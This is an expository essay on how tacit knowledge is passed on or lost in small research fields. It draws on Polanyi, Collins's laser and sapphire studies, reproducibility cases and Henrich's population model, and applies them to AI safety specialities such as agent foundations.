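# How tacit knowledge survives or dies when small research fields lose key people

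## Tacit knowledge, small fields and the people they depend on

In 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000, ended its technical work on agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what goals, reasoning and agency are. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a headcount of people working on the safety of artificial intelligence, lists about ten researchers in MIRI's team and eight in total across the three other groups with the same speciality. By these figures, the team that closed had employed more than half of the speciality's researchers.

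When a research team closes, its papers remain, but its members take with them whatever the papers left out. In most research that is a good deal, including which of the published methods actually work, what a bad result looks like before anyone can prove it is bad, and whom to ask. This is tacit knowledge, which is knowledge or ability that people pass on through personal contact but have not put, or cannot put, into words, formulas or diagrams. Explicit knowledge is in a form that a competent stranger can use without meeting its author. Turning tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge is called codification, and it always takes somebody's time. A field with twenty members often needs to codify what they know, while a field with ten thousand can usually do without codification because many others can do the same things when one member retires.

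### Polanyi's account

The idea of tacit knowledge goes back to Michael Polanyi (1891–1976), a Hungarian-born professor of physical chemistry at Manchester who later turned to philosophy. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts from the claim that there are "things that we know but cannot tell", and takes cycling as an example. A cyclist can keep a bicycle upright while having no idea how, or a completely wrong idea. Four years later, *The Tacit Dimension* gave the claim the wording that people now quote: "we can know more than we can tell".

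The slogan rests on a fairly precise account of attention. Polanyi distinguished focal knowing, which is knowing a thing by attending to it, from subsidiary knowing, which is relying on it while attending to something else. A batsman attends to the ball and relies on the bat, and if he looks at the bat, he misses the stroke. Similarly, anyone who repeats the word "table" twenty times while listening to the sound will find that it loses its meaning. Polanyi held that nobody can know the same detail in both ways at once. This makes it hard for experts to write instructions, because describing the details means attending to them, and the experts can then no longer rely on them as they did during the performance.

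Polanyi thought that recognising things has the same structure as physical skill, and drew his examples from laboratories and teaching hospitals. A textbook's list of symptoms is useless to a medical student who has not learned to apply it at the bedside. A taxonomist needs years of practice to place new insect specimens among the 800,000 species then known. Recognising faces is an everyday example. The British police of the time built likenesses from a file of 550 facial features, but a finished picture was only one clue among others. When investigators showed the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs photographs of his suspected accomplice, Gold, he hesitated, and he recognised Gold only after seeing a film of him walking about.

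Polanyi also had some experimental evidence. The psychologists Lazarus and McCleary flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects soon came to expect the shock at the right syllables, but they named the wrong ones when asked which they were. Anticipating a shock is very different from doing laboratory research, and Polanyi conceded that such studies covered only a narrow part of the subject. But the wrong answers suggest that someone with a working skill may give an honest but false account of it, so a departing researcher's careful notes could mislead a successor as well as leave things out.

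Codification can still help, and Polanyi did not deny this. Motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, which is useful in training. But a learner who has mastered these separate acts must still find the knack of combining them. On this view, pupils always have to discover by "intelligent effort" something the teacher could not tell them. In *What documents cannot do*, Burns (2021) applied the argument to scientific publishing. If people know more than they can tell, then documents can never communicate science completely, which is a difficulty for the movement to make science open by putting its documents online.

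The philosopher Larry Laudan called Polanyi's claim "unargued hogwash". He reasoned that if scientists use methods, it must be possible in principle to describe those methods in language, and that it would be odd if people could state their theories about the world but not their theories about how to investigate it. *The Trouble with 'Tacit Knowledge'*, a critique from research on cooperative work, quotes Laudan and objects more broadly that tacit knowledge is a "conceptual muddle" that draws attention away from how people instruct one another at work.

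Laudan's objection seems right as far as it goes. Polanyi's examples show that people often cannot describe what they do, and it doesn't follow that no description could exist. But for the question of what a field loses when somebody leaves, the possibility in principle matters much less than two practical matters: whether anyone wrote the description while the expert was still around, and whether a stranger could work from it. A complete physics of the bicycle would satisfy Laudan and would not keep a beginner upright. That is why the definition above covers both what nobody can write down and what nobody has bothered to. (The sociologist Harry Collins later separated five kinds of tacit knowledge according to why each stays unspoken.)

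### What a departing researcher takes away

The most obvious part of tacit knowledge is practical skill, such as getting a clean signal from an unreliable instrument or knowing which proof technique will overcome a particular obstacle. When a field loses this skill, somebody usually notices because an attempt fails.

Researchers also judge which problems are ripe, which results to distrust, and when to give up on a line of work. They often call this judgment research taste, and alignment researchers put some effort into teaching it. It looks a lot like diagnosis as Polanyi described it, because the researcher recognizes promise from signs they cannot list. Its absence is much harder to detect than a missing skill, because the team still produces competent work and it may take years for anyone to see that the work is on the wrong problems.

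Experienced members of a field also know who knows what. They remember that a colleague tried the obvious idea a decade ago and dropped it, know whose measurements need checking, and can send a newcomer to the one person with the answer. Much of this could be written down in a list, but people rarely make one, and those they do make go out of date.

In *Loss and Gain*, a lecture on the history of knowledge since 1750, the historian Peter Burke (2010) observed that some knowledge is always lost when a knowledgeable person dies, since nobody passes on everything. He added that tacit knowledge is especially vulnerable because it is in the heads of people who die or migrate. Most such losses do no lasting harm. Here, a key person is someone whose departure would leave a field or team unable to do something it could do before. Such a person need not be famous. A technician is a key person if nobody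 else can align the apparatus, while a celebrated professor with thirty capable former students may not be.

### Why small fields are different

A small field is a research area in which only a handful to a few hundred people have mastered the working methods. Few people know each method, sometimes only one or two, so the field can lose a whole capability when someone retires or falls ill.

Training a successor is the natural remedy, but a small field can still lose the knowledge afterwards because it has few posts. A student who has learned the method may find no job that uses it and move to a neighbouring field, where the skill fades from disuse.

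Small fields also do little replication. In a large field, strangers try to repeat published work, and when they fail, their complaints show what the write-up left out. If everyone who uses a method learned it from its inventor, nobody finds out that the written version doesn't work on its own until the inventor has gone and can no longer fill the gaps.

Finally, the work tends to be concentrated in one or two centres. Samo Burja, an essayist who writes about how institutions begin and decay, calls these single points of failure, and gives the example of one teacher whose bad judgment damages a whole class of students. Several centres that check one another's work would reduce the danger. Burja adds that people must also pass on the skill of keeping the centres coordinated, and that having more centres increases the risk of a schism.

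A small field may well pass on its methods faster than a large one, as long as the people with the tacit knowledge are present and willing to teach. Tacit knowledge passes by personal contact, and in a field of thirty people a newcomer can get to know most of the others within a year or so. The field is fragile because so much depends on those people staying.

### Living, dead and lost traditions

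It is tempting to judge whether knowledge has survived by looking for its books. Burja's essay is useful mainly as a warning against this. Burja sorts what he calls traditions of knowledge, bodies of knowledge that several generations have worked on, into three types:

- A living tradition has passed to people who comprehend it. Burja's example is cryptography. The content need not be fully accurate.
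- A dead tradition has passed on its outward forms, such as its texts, without the full understanding of how to practise it. Burja mentions scholars who can recite Aristotle but cannot argue as Aristotle did, and monks who chant the instructions for meditation instead of meditating.
- A lost tradition has not passed on at all. The theology of the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect, survives only in the words of its critics.

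Dead traditions are troublesome because they look alive from outside. They still have texts, teachers and perhaps a building. Students repeat what the teacher says without understanding it, and teachers who cannot tell the difference pass them. Burja calls the result counterfeit understanding. It can start innocently, as when a craftsman writes down every motion of the tool needed to carve a wooden toy horse but leaves out the pressure, not realising that it matters as much. An apprentice who has only the text will follow it faithfully and make bad horses. Burja thinks the best evidence of a living tradition is a chain of masters and apprentices whose work shows the same methods and ideas, and that people who really hold a tradition can extend it and rebuild missing parts.

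Burja did not count traditions or test these categories against a sample, and the claim that the "overwhelming odds" are that traditions die rests on examples. Some of the verdicts are open to dispute. Many philosophers would say they can argue in Aristotle's manner, and Burja gives no way to settle the question. The distinction between surviving texts and surviving understanding does not depend on those verdicts, since Polanyi's account of diagnosis and skill already implies it.

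### Four outcomes, and one that only looks like loss

When a key person leaves, one of four things can happen to what they knew. It may stay in use because colleagues or students at the same place can already do the work.

Tacit knowledge may move elsewhere when people leave. Burke's example is the flight of Jewish scholars from Central Europe in the 1930s. Historians have studied the benefit to the host countries more than the cost to the countries the scholars left, but Germany and Austria became more provincial as Britain and the United States became less so. Whether such a move counts as a loss depends on whose abilities are in question. A university that loses its only specialist to a rival loses the capability, but the field as a whole still has it.

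The knowledge may disappear and be recovered later with effort. Burke mentions cuneiform and the Maya glyphs, which scholars had to decipher because the inscriptions had outlasted everyone who could read them. Or the knowledge may be lost, with no successors and no record good enough to rebuild it from. That judgment is always somewhat provisional, since an observer in 1750 would have put cuneiform in this category.

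Knowledge can also be abandoned deliberately. Burke distinguishes between knowledge that is destroyed and knowledge that people discard because they have come to regard it as obsolete, and grants that discarding may be desirable or even necessary. Phrenology, the reading of character from the shape of the skull, was hugely popular in the nineteenth century and then declined steeply, and hardly anyone would call the disappearance of its practitioners a misfortune.

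Abandoning a method and losing it are easy to confuse, partly because people have a motive to confuse them. Burja imagines a country that has forgotten how to make swords and explains that it no longer needs them, since combat now favours spears. A reasonable test of whether a field has abandoned a method rather than lost it is whether it could still use the method if it wanted to. If it couldn't, the talk of new priorities may be covering a loss. The answer can change over time, however. Researchers who drop a method for good reasons can still return to it, but if they die without having taught it, the method is no longer available, and by then opinion may have changed. European doctors took acupuncture seriously in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, rejected it as Western medicine came to define itself as scientific, and became interested again only in the late 1960s and 1970s. They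 could return to it fairly easily because practitioners in China had never stopped. A small field that drops one of its own methods may have no practitioners elsewhere to learn it from again.

### AI alignment as a young field

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals and respect the limits that their developers intend. It is part of AI safety, which also includes security, testing and policy, and the available headcounts are for this wider area. The two oldest organisations in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* are MIRI, from 2000, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, from 2005; it lists both as closed in 2024. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand did by 2025. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates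 about 1,100 people, of whom roughly 600 do technical research. This estimate is based on team pages, LinkedIn and published output, and leaves out people who work on safety only some of the time. One reader, noting that each revision had raised the figures for past years, suggested that the true number might be 50 to 100 per cent higher. The newest estimate, in Qureshi's *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (2026), is a few thousand people, on a looser definition that covers the most important challenges from AI in general. Publications have grown faster than staff. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found 34 AI safety papers at the venues it examined in 2020, or 0.5 per cent of accepted papers, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 per cent.

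By these figures the field as a whole is probably no longer small, but many of its specialities still are. The 2025 list has about 120 people in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, spread over ten groups. It has 18 in agent foundations, and that figure still includes the ten at MIRI. The breakdown is crude because each organisation gets a single label, so a researcher with an unusual speciality at a large company isn't counted under that speciality. Even if agent foundations really had three times as many people, most of them could name most of the others, while the headcount of the field as a whole was growing by about a fifth every year.

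## Why written instructions often fail to transfer a technique

Polanyi argued mostly from examples such as cycling and diagnosis, where nobody expects a manual to be enough. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied whether physicists could rely on publications for one new piece of equipment. He found no laboratory that had managed with the publications alone, even though physicists publish equations and circuit diagrams that a competent colleague ought to be able to follow.

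### The TEA laser

A gas laser can produce more power at higher gas pressure, but the electric discharge that drives it then tends to collapse into an arc instead of spreading evenly through the gas. The transversely excited atmospheric pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser, avoids this by using pulses too short for an arc to form. The discharge also runs across the laser's axis instead of along it, which keeps the voltage manageable. A Canadian defence laboratory first got one working in early 1968, but official secrecy delayed the announcement until 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler type could make another in a few days.

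Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the technique for building a TEA laser reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, by asking each laboratory for the names of others (snowball sampling). Because this method can miss people whom nobody else knows, Collins also sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, went through research grant applications, and searched for papers that cited the original work. These checks found three, four and one of the seven laboratories respectively, and no new ones. Collins interviewed members of all seven in some depth, and later did the same at the five North American laboratories involved in passing the technique to Britain. Success was easy to define, because the laser either worked or didn't. Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that a working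 one could make the laboratory wall smoke.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a TEA laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, though several people had tried. Apart from the Canadian originators, every laboratory that succeeded had learned through visits and telephone calls to a laboratory with a working laser, or through a transfer of staff. Four of the twelve transfers Collins mapped involved somebody moving for a longer period. The teacher also needed to have built a laser. Collins twice heard of failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never made one.

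Part of the trouble was that a circuit diagram shows which parts connect but not how far apart they are. People who worked only from the diagram put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead to the top electrode too long. A long lead has a high inductance, which means it resists rapid changes in current, and the laser would not work with it. Visitors to a successful laboratory had seen the metal framework that held the capacitor close to the electrode, and they built one too.

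The source laboratory supplied equations for the electrodes' curved shape, the Rogowski profile, and gave the impression that they had to be machined very accurately. One laboratory could not overcome the difficulties. Another British laboratory had shaped its electrodes roughly with templates and a file, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both were completely successful. The equations described the ideal shape but not how much error the laser would tolerate, and the source laboratory apparently didn't know either. Collins estimated that the British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

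The British laboratories in Collins's study mostly didn't talk to each other, for reasons that had little to do with Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge. Their main British source of help was a government defence laboratory that Collins called Grimbledon, which could be more open because it was too far ahead to feel threatened. The other six laboratories made fifteen possible pairs, and in eight of these the two had not heard of each other's work on the laser. When Collins told them, they still made no contact. University groups worried that larger laboratories would pick up their ideas and get ahead of them. Nobody reported being refused a visit outright, but a host might show only part of the apparatus, or answer questions without volunteering anything, so a visitor who didn't know what to ask would learn little. One scientist admitted to having told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but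 not the whole truth". A member of the Canadian laboratory took a similar view of journal articles, which in this person's experience always prove that the authors have done something and never enable anyone else to do it.

The written sources failed partly because people held things back, and Collins's interviews can't fully distinguish what the builders withheld from what they were unable to say. Candour alone probably wouldn't have been enough. One builder had four theories of how the laser worked, all contradicting each other. A British group outside the sample made what looked to them like an exact copy of a successful laser, couldn't get it to work, and gave up. When an unusually full article appeared, with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers, the American laboratory that set out to follow it began by phoning the authors about the tolerances, and because of the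 call decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. Collins published before the outcome of that attempt was known, so it isn't evidence that very detailed instructions fail. Collins also conceded that a new, experimental technique was probably an unusually good case for the argument.

### The Q of sapphire

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a later case in which rivalry plays a much smaller part. Collins followed it partly by watching the experiments. The quality factor, or Q, of an object measures how slowly it loses energy when it vibrates, so a bell that rings for a long time has a high Q. For an object vibrating at frequency f, Q = πfτ, where τ is the time the vibration takes to shrink to about 37 per cent of its starting size. Physicists designing gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q because they add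 less noise, and sapphire looked like the best material.

For about twenty years, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported quality factors (Q) of up to 4 × 10⁸ for sapphire at room temperature. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match this, but until the summer of 1999 none had measured a Q above about 5 × 10⁷, an eighth of the Moscow figure. The crystals vibrated about 40,000 times a second, so the decay time (τ) was about 53 minutes for the Moscow figure and less than seven minutes for the best Western one.

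The method sounds simple. The experimenter hangs a crystal a few centimetres long in a loop of thread or wire, pumps the air out of the chamber, sets the crystal ringing with an electric field and uses a small laser to follow the decay. However, the crystal also loses energy to the thread, the clamp and the remaining air, and these losses add up:

1/Q (measured) = 1/Q (crystal) + 1/Q (apparatus)

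If the apparatus causes seven-eighths of the total loss, a crystal with a true Q of 4 × 10⁸ gives a reading of 5 × 10⁷. Differences in how people hung their crystals could therefore explain the whole gap between Moscow and the West, but so could better crystals in Moscow. Russian work on sapphire had begun in connection with missile guidance, and the Moscow group did nothing to dispel the idea that it had special material.

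In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and soon afterwards a Moscow experimenter, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group tried twenty different suspensions over three weeks without measuring a Q above about 2 × 10⁷. When they told Checkhov, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that the piece was not as good as he had said. He brought another piece in 1999, and in mid-June, after a 90-hour week in the laboratory, the group measured a Q above 10⁸. American-grown sapphire gave a similar result, which largely rules out the theory about special crystals. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

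The group said they had learned patience most of all. Previously, if several runs in a morning gave the same Q, they were tempted to accept it. Checkhov would spend days making tiny changes to the set-up before he believed such a result.

Checkhov could do this partly because his runs were quicker. The Glasgow group had been pumping down its chamber for about two and a half hours before each measurement. Checkhov halved the time by accepting a vacuum ten to a hundred times poorer, and used the best vacuum only for the final measurement. He also used as short a thread as possible. The natural frequencies of a long thread are close together, so one of them can easily match the crystal's frequency and drain its energy. The Glasgow group had used longer threads, comparable to those planned for the full-size detectors, and had to set the length more carefully.

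The thread's material also mattered. Glasgow had used steel piano wire, and Checkhov supplied fine Chinese silk, which compresses a little and so allows some leeway in the clamping. Tungsten wire could roughly double the Q, but it needed very careful clamping, and nobody could describe how much polish it needed, so the experimenters kept it for final measurements.

A book by Braginsky and two colleagues, available in English since 1985, recommends a fatty film such as pork fat where the thread touches the crystal, but the right amount is very hard to describe. Too little makes the thread stick and slip, and too much makes the crystal wobble. Checkhov showed the Glasgow group two methods. One was to grease a thicker Italian thread with lard, wipe it, hang the crystal from it and then remove the crystal, which left a thin ring of fat for the fine thread to sit in. The other was to run the fine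 thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The group adopted the ear method, found that only some people had the right kind of skin, and began to write entries such as "Fred-greased Russian thread" in its notebooks.

### Five reasons why knowledge stays unspoken

Collins used the case to separate five kinds of tacit knowledge.

| Kind | Why it stays unspoken | In the sapphire case |
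|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert keeps a trick back, or a journal has no room for it | A poorer vacuum is good enough for trial runs, which a published report would probably not mention |
| Mismatched salience | Expert and learner attend to different details, so the expert doesn't think to mention something and the learner doesn't know to ask | The thread should be very short. The Russian book has a drawing of a short one, but readers could easily take it as schematic |
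| Ostensive | Words and pictures cannot convey it, but pointing, demonstrating or feeling can | How much grease is enough, and how much care to take over the clamp |
| Unrecognized | The expert does something important without realising it, and the learner picks up the habit | Aspects of the thread and its clamping whose importance emerged only as the two groups worked together |
| Uncognized | People do it without knowing how, as when they speak their native language | No clear example, because both groups already shared the general language of science |

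The matches are approximate. Collins assigns most of the details to more than one kind, and puts the greasing under three.

What a writer can do about a missing detail depends on why it is missing. Concealed knowledge can be written down if the author is willing and has enough pages. To address mismatched salience, an author has to guess which of countless details an unknown reader will get wrong. Nobody can write down unrecognized knowledge, because nobody yet knows it exists. This can change as researchers understand their experiments better, and eventually somebody may build a machine that performs the whole procedure and that anyone can operate. A field with few users may never get such a machine, because few people would want it.

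### How trust kept Glasgow trying

The Glasgow group went almost a year without a high reading and had not seen one in Moscow either. Many groups would have concluded that the Russians were wrong, especially after the confusion over the crystal. Collins remarks that people would say such an episode almost disproved a paranormal effect.

The group was confident because its members had worked next to Checkhov. Its leader recalled that the readings improved when Checkhov adjusted something, and that the changes he warned against did make things worse. These small predictions let the group test his competence long before it could test his main result.

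There were also less personal reasons to believe the Moscow result. It broke no scientific law, and Braginsky was well known in the West for his theoretical work. The formula for the losses also shows that most mistakes in this experiment lower the measured Q, and it is hard to make a crystal ring for too long by mistake. A low reading in Glasgow was therefore weak evidence against a high one in Moscow.

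Trust matters because it affects how long people persevere. One physicist told Collins that nobody would believe a helium–neon laser could work unless they already knew it did, because lining it up takes so much patience. Collins suggested that papers should report how many attempts a result took, which might help encourage distant readers to keep trying.

Trust can also keep people working on a false result. If every failed repetition might only show that the second group lacks the skill, no failure counts against the original claim. Glasgow's confidence looks justified mainly because the group eventually matched the Moscow result on more than one crystal. Collins mentions that an Australian group reported an independent replication in July 1999, using tungsten wire. Personal contact was therefore probably not strictly necessary, although nobody in the West had matched the Moscow results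 without it in the previous two decades.

### Two expert laboratories and one protocol

In both physics cases, the learners were trying to catch up with someone more skilled. In 2014, Hines and colleagues described a case from breast-cancer research in which both sides were experts. As David Crotty recounts in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Reproducible Research* (2014), Mina Bissell's laboratory in Berkeley was collaborating with a group in Boston. Both laboratories broke breast tissue into individual cells and then sorted them by type with fluorescence-activated cell sorting, in which a machine separates cells by their fluorescent labels. They used the same tissues and protocol, but their results did not agree.

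The laboratories spent a year going through every aspect of the process before they found the cause, which was a difference in how fast they stirred the tissue while breaking it down. According to a reader's comment on Crotty's article, comparing the written protocols had not revealed the difference, and the groups found it only when they did the experiment side by side. Crotty thought the search took so long because stirring is such a basic step, and the more complex parts of the procedure seemed likelier causes. In Collins's terms, this looks like unrecognized knowledge on both sides, perhaps with some mismatched salience.

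Delays of this length are apparently common in the field. Bissell (2013), in *The risks of the replication drive*, wrote that people in the Berkeley laboratory often need months, if not a year, to repeat some of its own experiments, even with help from the original authors. Bissell advises outsiders who cannot repeat a result to visit the laboratory that produced it or invite someone from there. Bissell was arguing against a plan for independent companies to check published findings, and had an obvious interest in explanations that favour the original authors.

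Some failures come from differences in materials rather than missing skill. Bissell also describes collaborators at Genentech who had worked in the Berkeley laboratory and knew its methods well, but still could not reproduce its cell colonies. The two groups exchanged materials and traced the problem to cells from an outside cell bank. Crotty knew of two laboratories that moved to new universities and could not repeat their own results until they found small differences in the local water. In such cases nobody has the missing knowledge, tacit or otherwise, and a visit helps only because it lets people compare materials.

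### Could somebody have written it down?

Adding a stirring speed to a protocol would take a few seconds. In *The explicit economics of knowledge codification and tacitness* (2000), the economists Cowan, David and Foray object that most so-called tacit knowledge is only knowledge that nobody has paid to write down. On this view, people codify what they know when the benefits exceed the costs, and what remains unwritten mostly wasn't worth the trouble of codifying.

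The cases above support the economists more than one might expect. Most of the crucial details, once found, could be written in one sentence, such as an instruction to keep the lead or the thread short. Researchers also have little reason to write such things down. The biology methods journal that Crotty used to edit offered scientists a peer-reviewed publication in return for a detailed protocol, but its editors still had to commission nearly everything they published.

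Written instructions can work well when researchers put enough effort into them. *A Multi-center Study on the Reproducibility of Drug-Response Assays* (Niepel, Hafner and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which five research centres started with identical cells and drugs and a detailed protocol. Their first estimates of drug potency still differed by up to 200-fold. One centre had replaced direct counting of living cells with a common chemical test that seemed equivalent but gave different results for some drugs. Another used image software that counted dead cells as living. After the team traced these differences, the error between centres was within about 2.5-fold for 90 per cent of the potency measurements. Two years after the first round, a new technician with no experience of such tests could match the earlier results. However, this technician had an easier task than someone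 starting from the protocol in a laboratory where nobody has the skill, because the technician worked at the centre that had led the search, with the same automated equipment and an experienced scientist from the original study still there.

Lithgow, Driscoll and Phillips had a similar experience with three laboratories that measured worm lifespans. They needed more than a year of pilot experiments and discussion "in excruciating detail" to remove almost all the systematic differences in survival, according to the University of Oregon article *UO's Phillips featured in Nature commentary and podcast*. In an account from the Buck Institute, Lithgow's employer, Driscoll credits documenting everything the laboratories did. The sites eventually agreed closely, though single trials still varied a good deal. As in the drug study, the people who wrote the instructions could already do the experiment,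 and they could see where the instructions went wrong because they kept comparing results.

In the sapphire paper, which came out a year after the economists' article and doesn't mention it, Collins gives two reasons to doubt that codification can ever be complete. One is that whatever people put into words rests on other abilities that they cannot explain. Collins illustrated this in 1974 with algebra. A student learning to solve equations must also know that x means the same in chalk as in print, that a capital X may mean something else, and that x may have different values in two equations. A teacher could keep adding to the list, but it would only record past uses of x and could not show the student how to handle the next one. The other reason is that new experiments always go through a stage when nobody fully understands them, and during that stage some of the skill passes only from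 person to person.

The economists are probably right that a field with enough money could write down most individual details, and Collins accepts that unrecognized knowledge often becomes explicit in time. But the economists' objection understates how much of the work lies in discovering what to write. Two laboratories spent a year finding the instruction about stirring. Finding it also required two groups that could both do the experiment but were getting different answers, and a small field may not have a second group.

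### What each view predicts when an expert leaves

If the economists are right, a field loses a technique mainly because nobody thought it worth the cost of recording. Most lost techniques should then be ones that few people wanted, and a field should be able to prevent other losses by paying for documentation before a key person goes. A competent stranger with good records might be slow at first but should eventually learn the technique.

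Collins's work suggests that the records will seem complete to the person who wrote them but will fail at some ordinary-looking step. A colleague who has read everything and discussed it with the expert, but has never done the work, will probably do no better than the people who had all the particulars of the TEA laser. Without the expert, successors cannot easily tell whether they are doing the experiment badly or the original result was wrong, and they will tend to give up sooner than Glasgow did. Someone may rediscover the technique independently, but the field cannot rely on that happening.

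On both views, an expert can write down concealed knowledge before leaving if somebody asks. The views differ most over a technique that only one person has mastered. The economists' argument implies that this person should spend the last few months writing. Collins's findings imply that a newcomer should spend those months attempting the work while the expert watches, and that the notes should cover whatever goes wrong.

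## How the risk of loss depends on the number of skilled people

A newcomer who learns by practising under an expert usually ends up somewhat worse than the expert, and occasionally better. In a large field, the rare improvements can make up for the usual losses because the next newcomers can learn from whoever turned out best. In a small field, there may be nobody who turned out better than the expert, and then the skill declines a little with each generation of students. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich turned this argument into a model for calculating how many learners are needed to maintain a skill.

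### Henrich's model

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, modelled a population of N people who each have some level of skill, z, at a task such as making fishing nets. Everyone in the next generation tries to copy the most skilled person. The typical learner falls short of that person's skill by an amount α, which is large for skills that are hard to pick up by watching. Learners' results also vary through guesswork, luck and experiment, and β measures the spread.

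Henrich drew each learner's result from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side, and put its peak at α below the teacher's level. The average of this curve lies above its peak by εβ, where ε is about 0.577. The best of N people lies, on average, β ln N above the group's average, where ln is the natural logarithm. So a generation that copies the best person gains β ln N by its choice of teacher and then loses α − εβ in the copying. The change in average skill is the difference between the two:

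Δz = β ln N − (α − εβ) = −α + β(ε + ln N)

Setting this to zero gives the smallest population that can keep the skill at its present level:

N* = exp(α/β − ε)

The threshold is about 83 people if α/β is 5 and about 616 if it is 7, and each increase of 1 in the ratio multiplies the threshold by about 2.7. Roughly one learner in 150 does better than the teacher at a ratio of 5, and roughly one in 1,100 at a ratio of 7. In a population at the threshold, no learner does better than the teacher in somewhat more than half of generations, but gains in the other generations make up for the losses.

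A population of 1,000 could therefore sustain both skills. If it fell to 500, people would keep getting better at the easier skill, but the harder one would begin to decline. Halving the population lowers Δz by 0.69β, whether it falls from 1,000 to 500 or from 20 to 10. The fall matters more when the skill was already close to its threshold.

Variety among learners is therefore also useful. A field whose students all make the same mistakes has a large α and a small β, so it needs far more students than one whose students make different mistakes.

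Nobody has measured α/β for a research skill, so the model can't be used to calculate how many people agent foundations needs, but it does give a rough sense of scale. The 18 people in the 2025 headcount could sustain skills with a ratio of up to about 3.5, the eight outside MIRI up to about 2.7, and the 120 people in interpretability up to about 5.4. Good written instructions would help by lowering α, though the laser and sapphire cases suggest that they sometimes lower it less than their writers expect.

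The least realistic assumption for a research field is that every learner finds and copies the best person. Most students learn mainly from their own supervisor. Henrich considered a similar case, in which a fraction p of learners copy the best person and the rest copy their parents. He found that skill changes p times as fast but the threshold stays the same. However, his calculation leaves out any loss of skill in learning from parents. If that loss is as large as in learning from anyone else, only the learners who copy the best person can be relied on to maintain the top level of skill, and the threshold could as much as double when p is one half.

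### The dispute over Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain the history of Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. People in Tasmania were making bone tools at least 18,000 years ago, but these became rarer from about 8,000 years ago and had disappeared by about 3,500 years ago. Stone tools became somewhat finer over the same period.

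Henrich argues that isolation left enough learners to sustain the easy skills but too few to sustain the hard ones. He estimated that there were roughly 800 learners at European contact. Having too small a population would also explain why nobody brought the lost tools back for good. An inventive person might well make one again, but the skill would decay as it had before.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, objected that bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians certainly stopped making, since Henrich's longer list includes tools they may never have had. Bone points are also easy to make, by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets and bark canoes, which are harder to make. If this is right, Tasmania is poor evidence for the model, because an easy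 skill disappeared while harder ones survived.

The critics also doubted that people in small societies copy the best performer. Many studies found that they learn mainly from their parents, and in simulations the link between population size and skill disappeared when learners copied only a parent or followed the majority. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*. They left Tasmania for a separate paper but defended the assumption that people copy the best performer, arguing that people typically learn from their parents first and later from someone better. Aka boys in central Africa, for example, learn from great elephant hunters.

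Comparisons between living or historically recorded societies have given mixed results. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, and six found no effect of population size. Several found that tools were more complex where the environment was riskier. One of the critics, Mark Collard, had himself found an effect of population size. His paper with Ruttle and colleagues, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), compared 40 groups of farmers and herders and found that the larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits.

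Henrich and colleagues answered that the negative studies used census counts, while the model concerns the number of people who share information. A small band in regular contact with its neighbours may belong to a large pool of learners. This is a fair reading of the model, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because anyone can blame a negative result on unmeasured contacts. Derex and Mesoudi, in *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures*, add that the number of learners limits how complex a population's tools can become, and that people also need a reason to make complex tools. The field evidence therefore leaves the size of the effect very uncertain. Research fields might be easier to study than ancient societies, because visits, joint papers and supervision leave records.

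### Experiments with groups of different sizes

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of unmeasured contacts because the experimenter decides who can learn from whom. In *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity*, Derex, Beugin and colleagues (2013) put 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The students watched videos on how to draw an arrowhead and a fishing net on a computer. The net earned more but was harder to make. In each of 15 rounds, a student made one of the two, saw the other group members' scores, and could study the steps behind one design.

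The small groups never improved the arrowheads, and their nets became simpler (Yong, 2013, *Bigger groups mean complex cultures*). The larger groups improved the arrowheads and kept the nets as good as the original. The groups of eight and sixteen did about equally well (Science News Explores, *Bigger groups make better tools*), so the benefit of size may level off, at least for this task.

Some groups lost the net altogether:

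| Group size | Groups making only arrowheads in the last round | Share | Share expected from headcount alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 of 15 | 53% | 64% |
| 4 | 5 of 12 | 42% | 41% |
| 8 | 2 of 12 | 17% | 17% |
| 16 | 1 of 12 | 8% | 3% |

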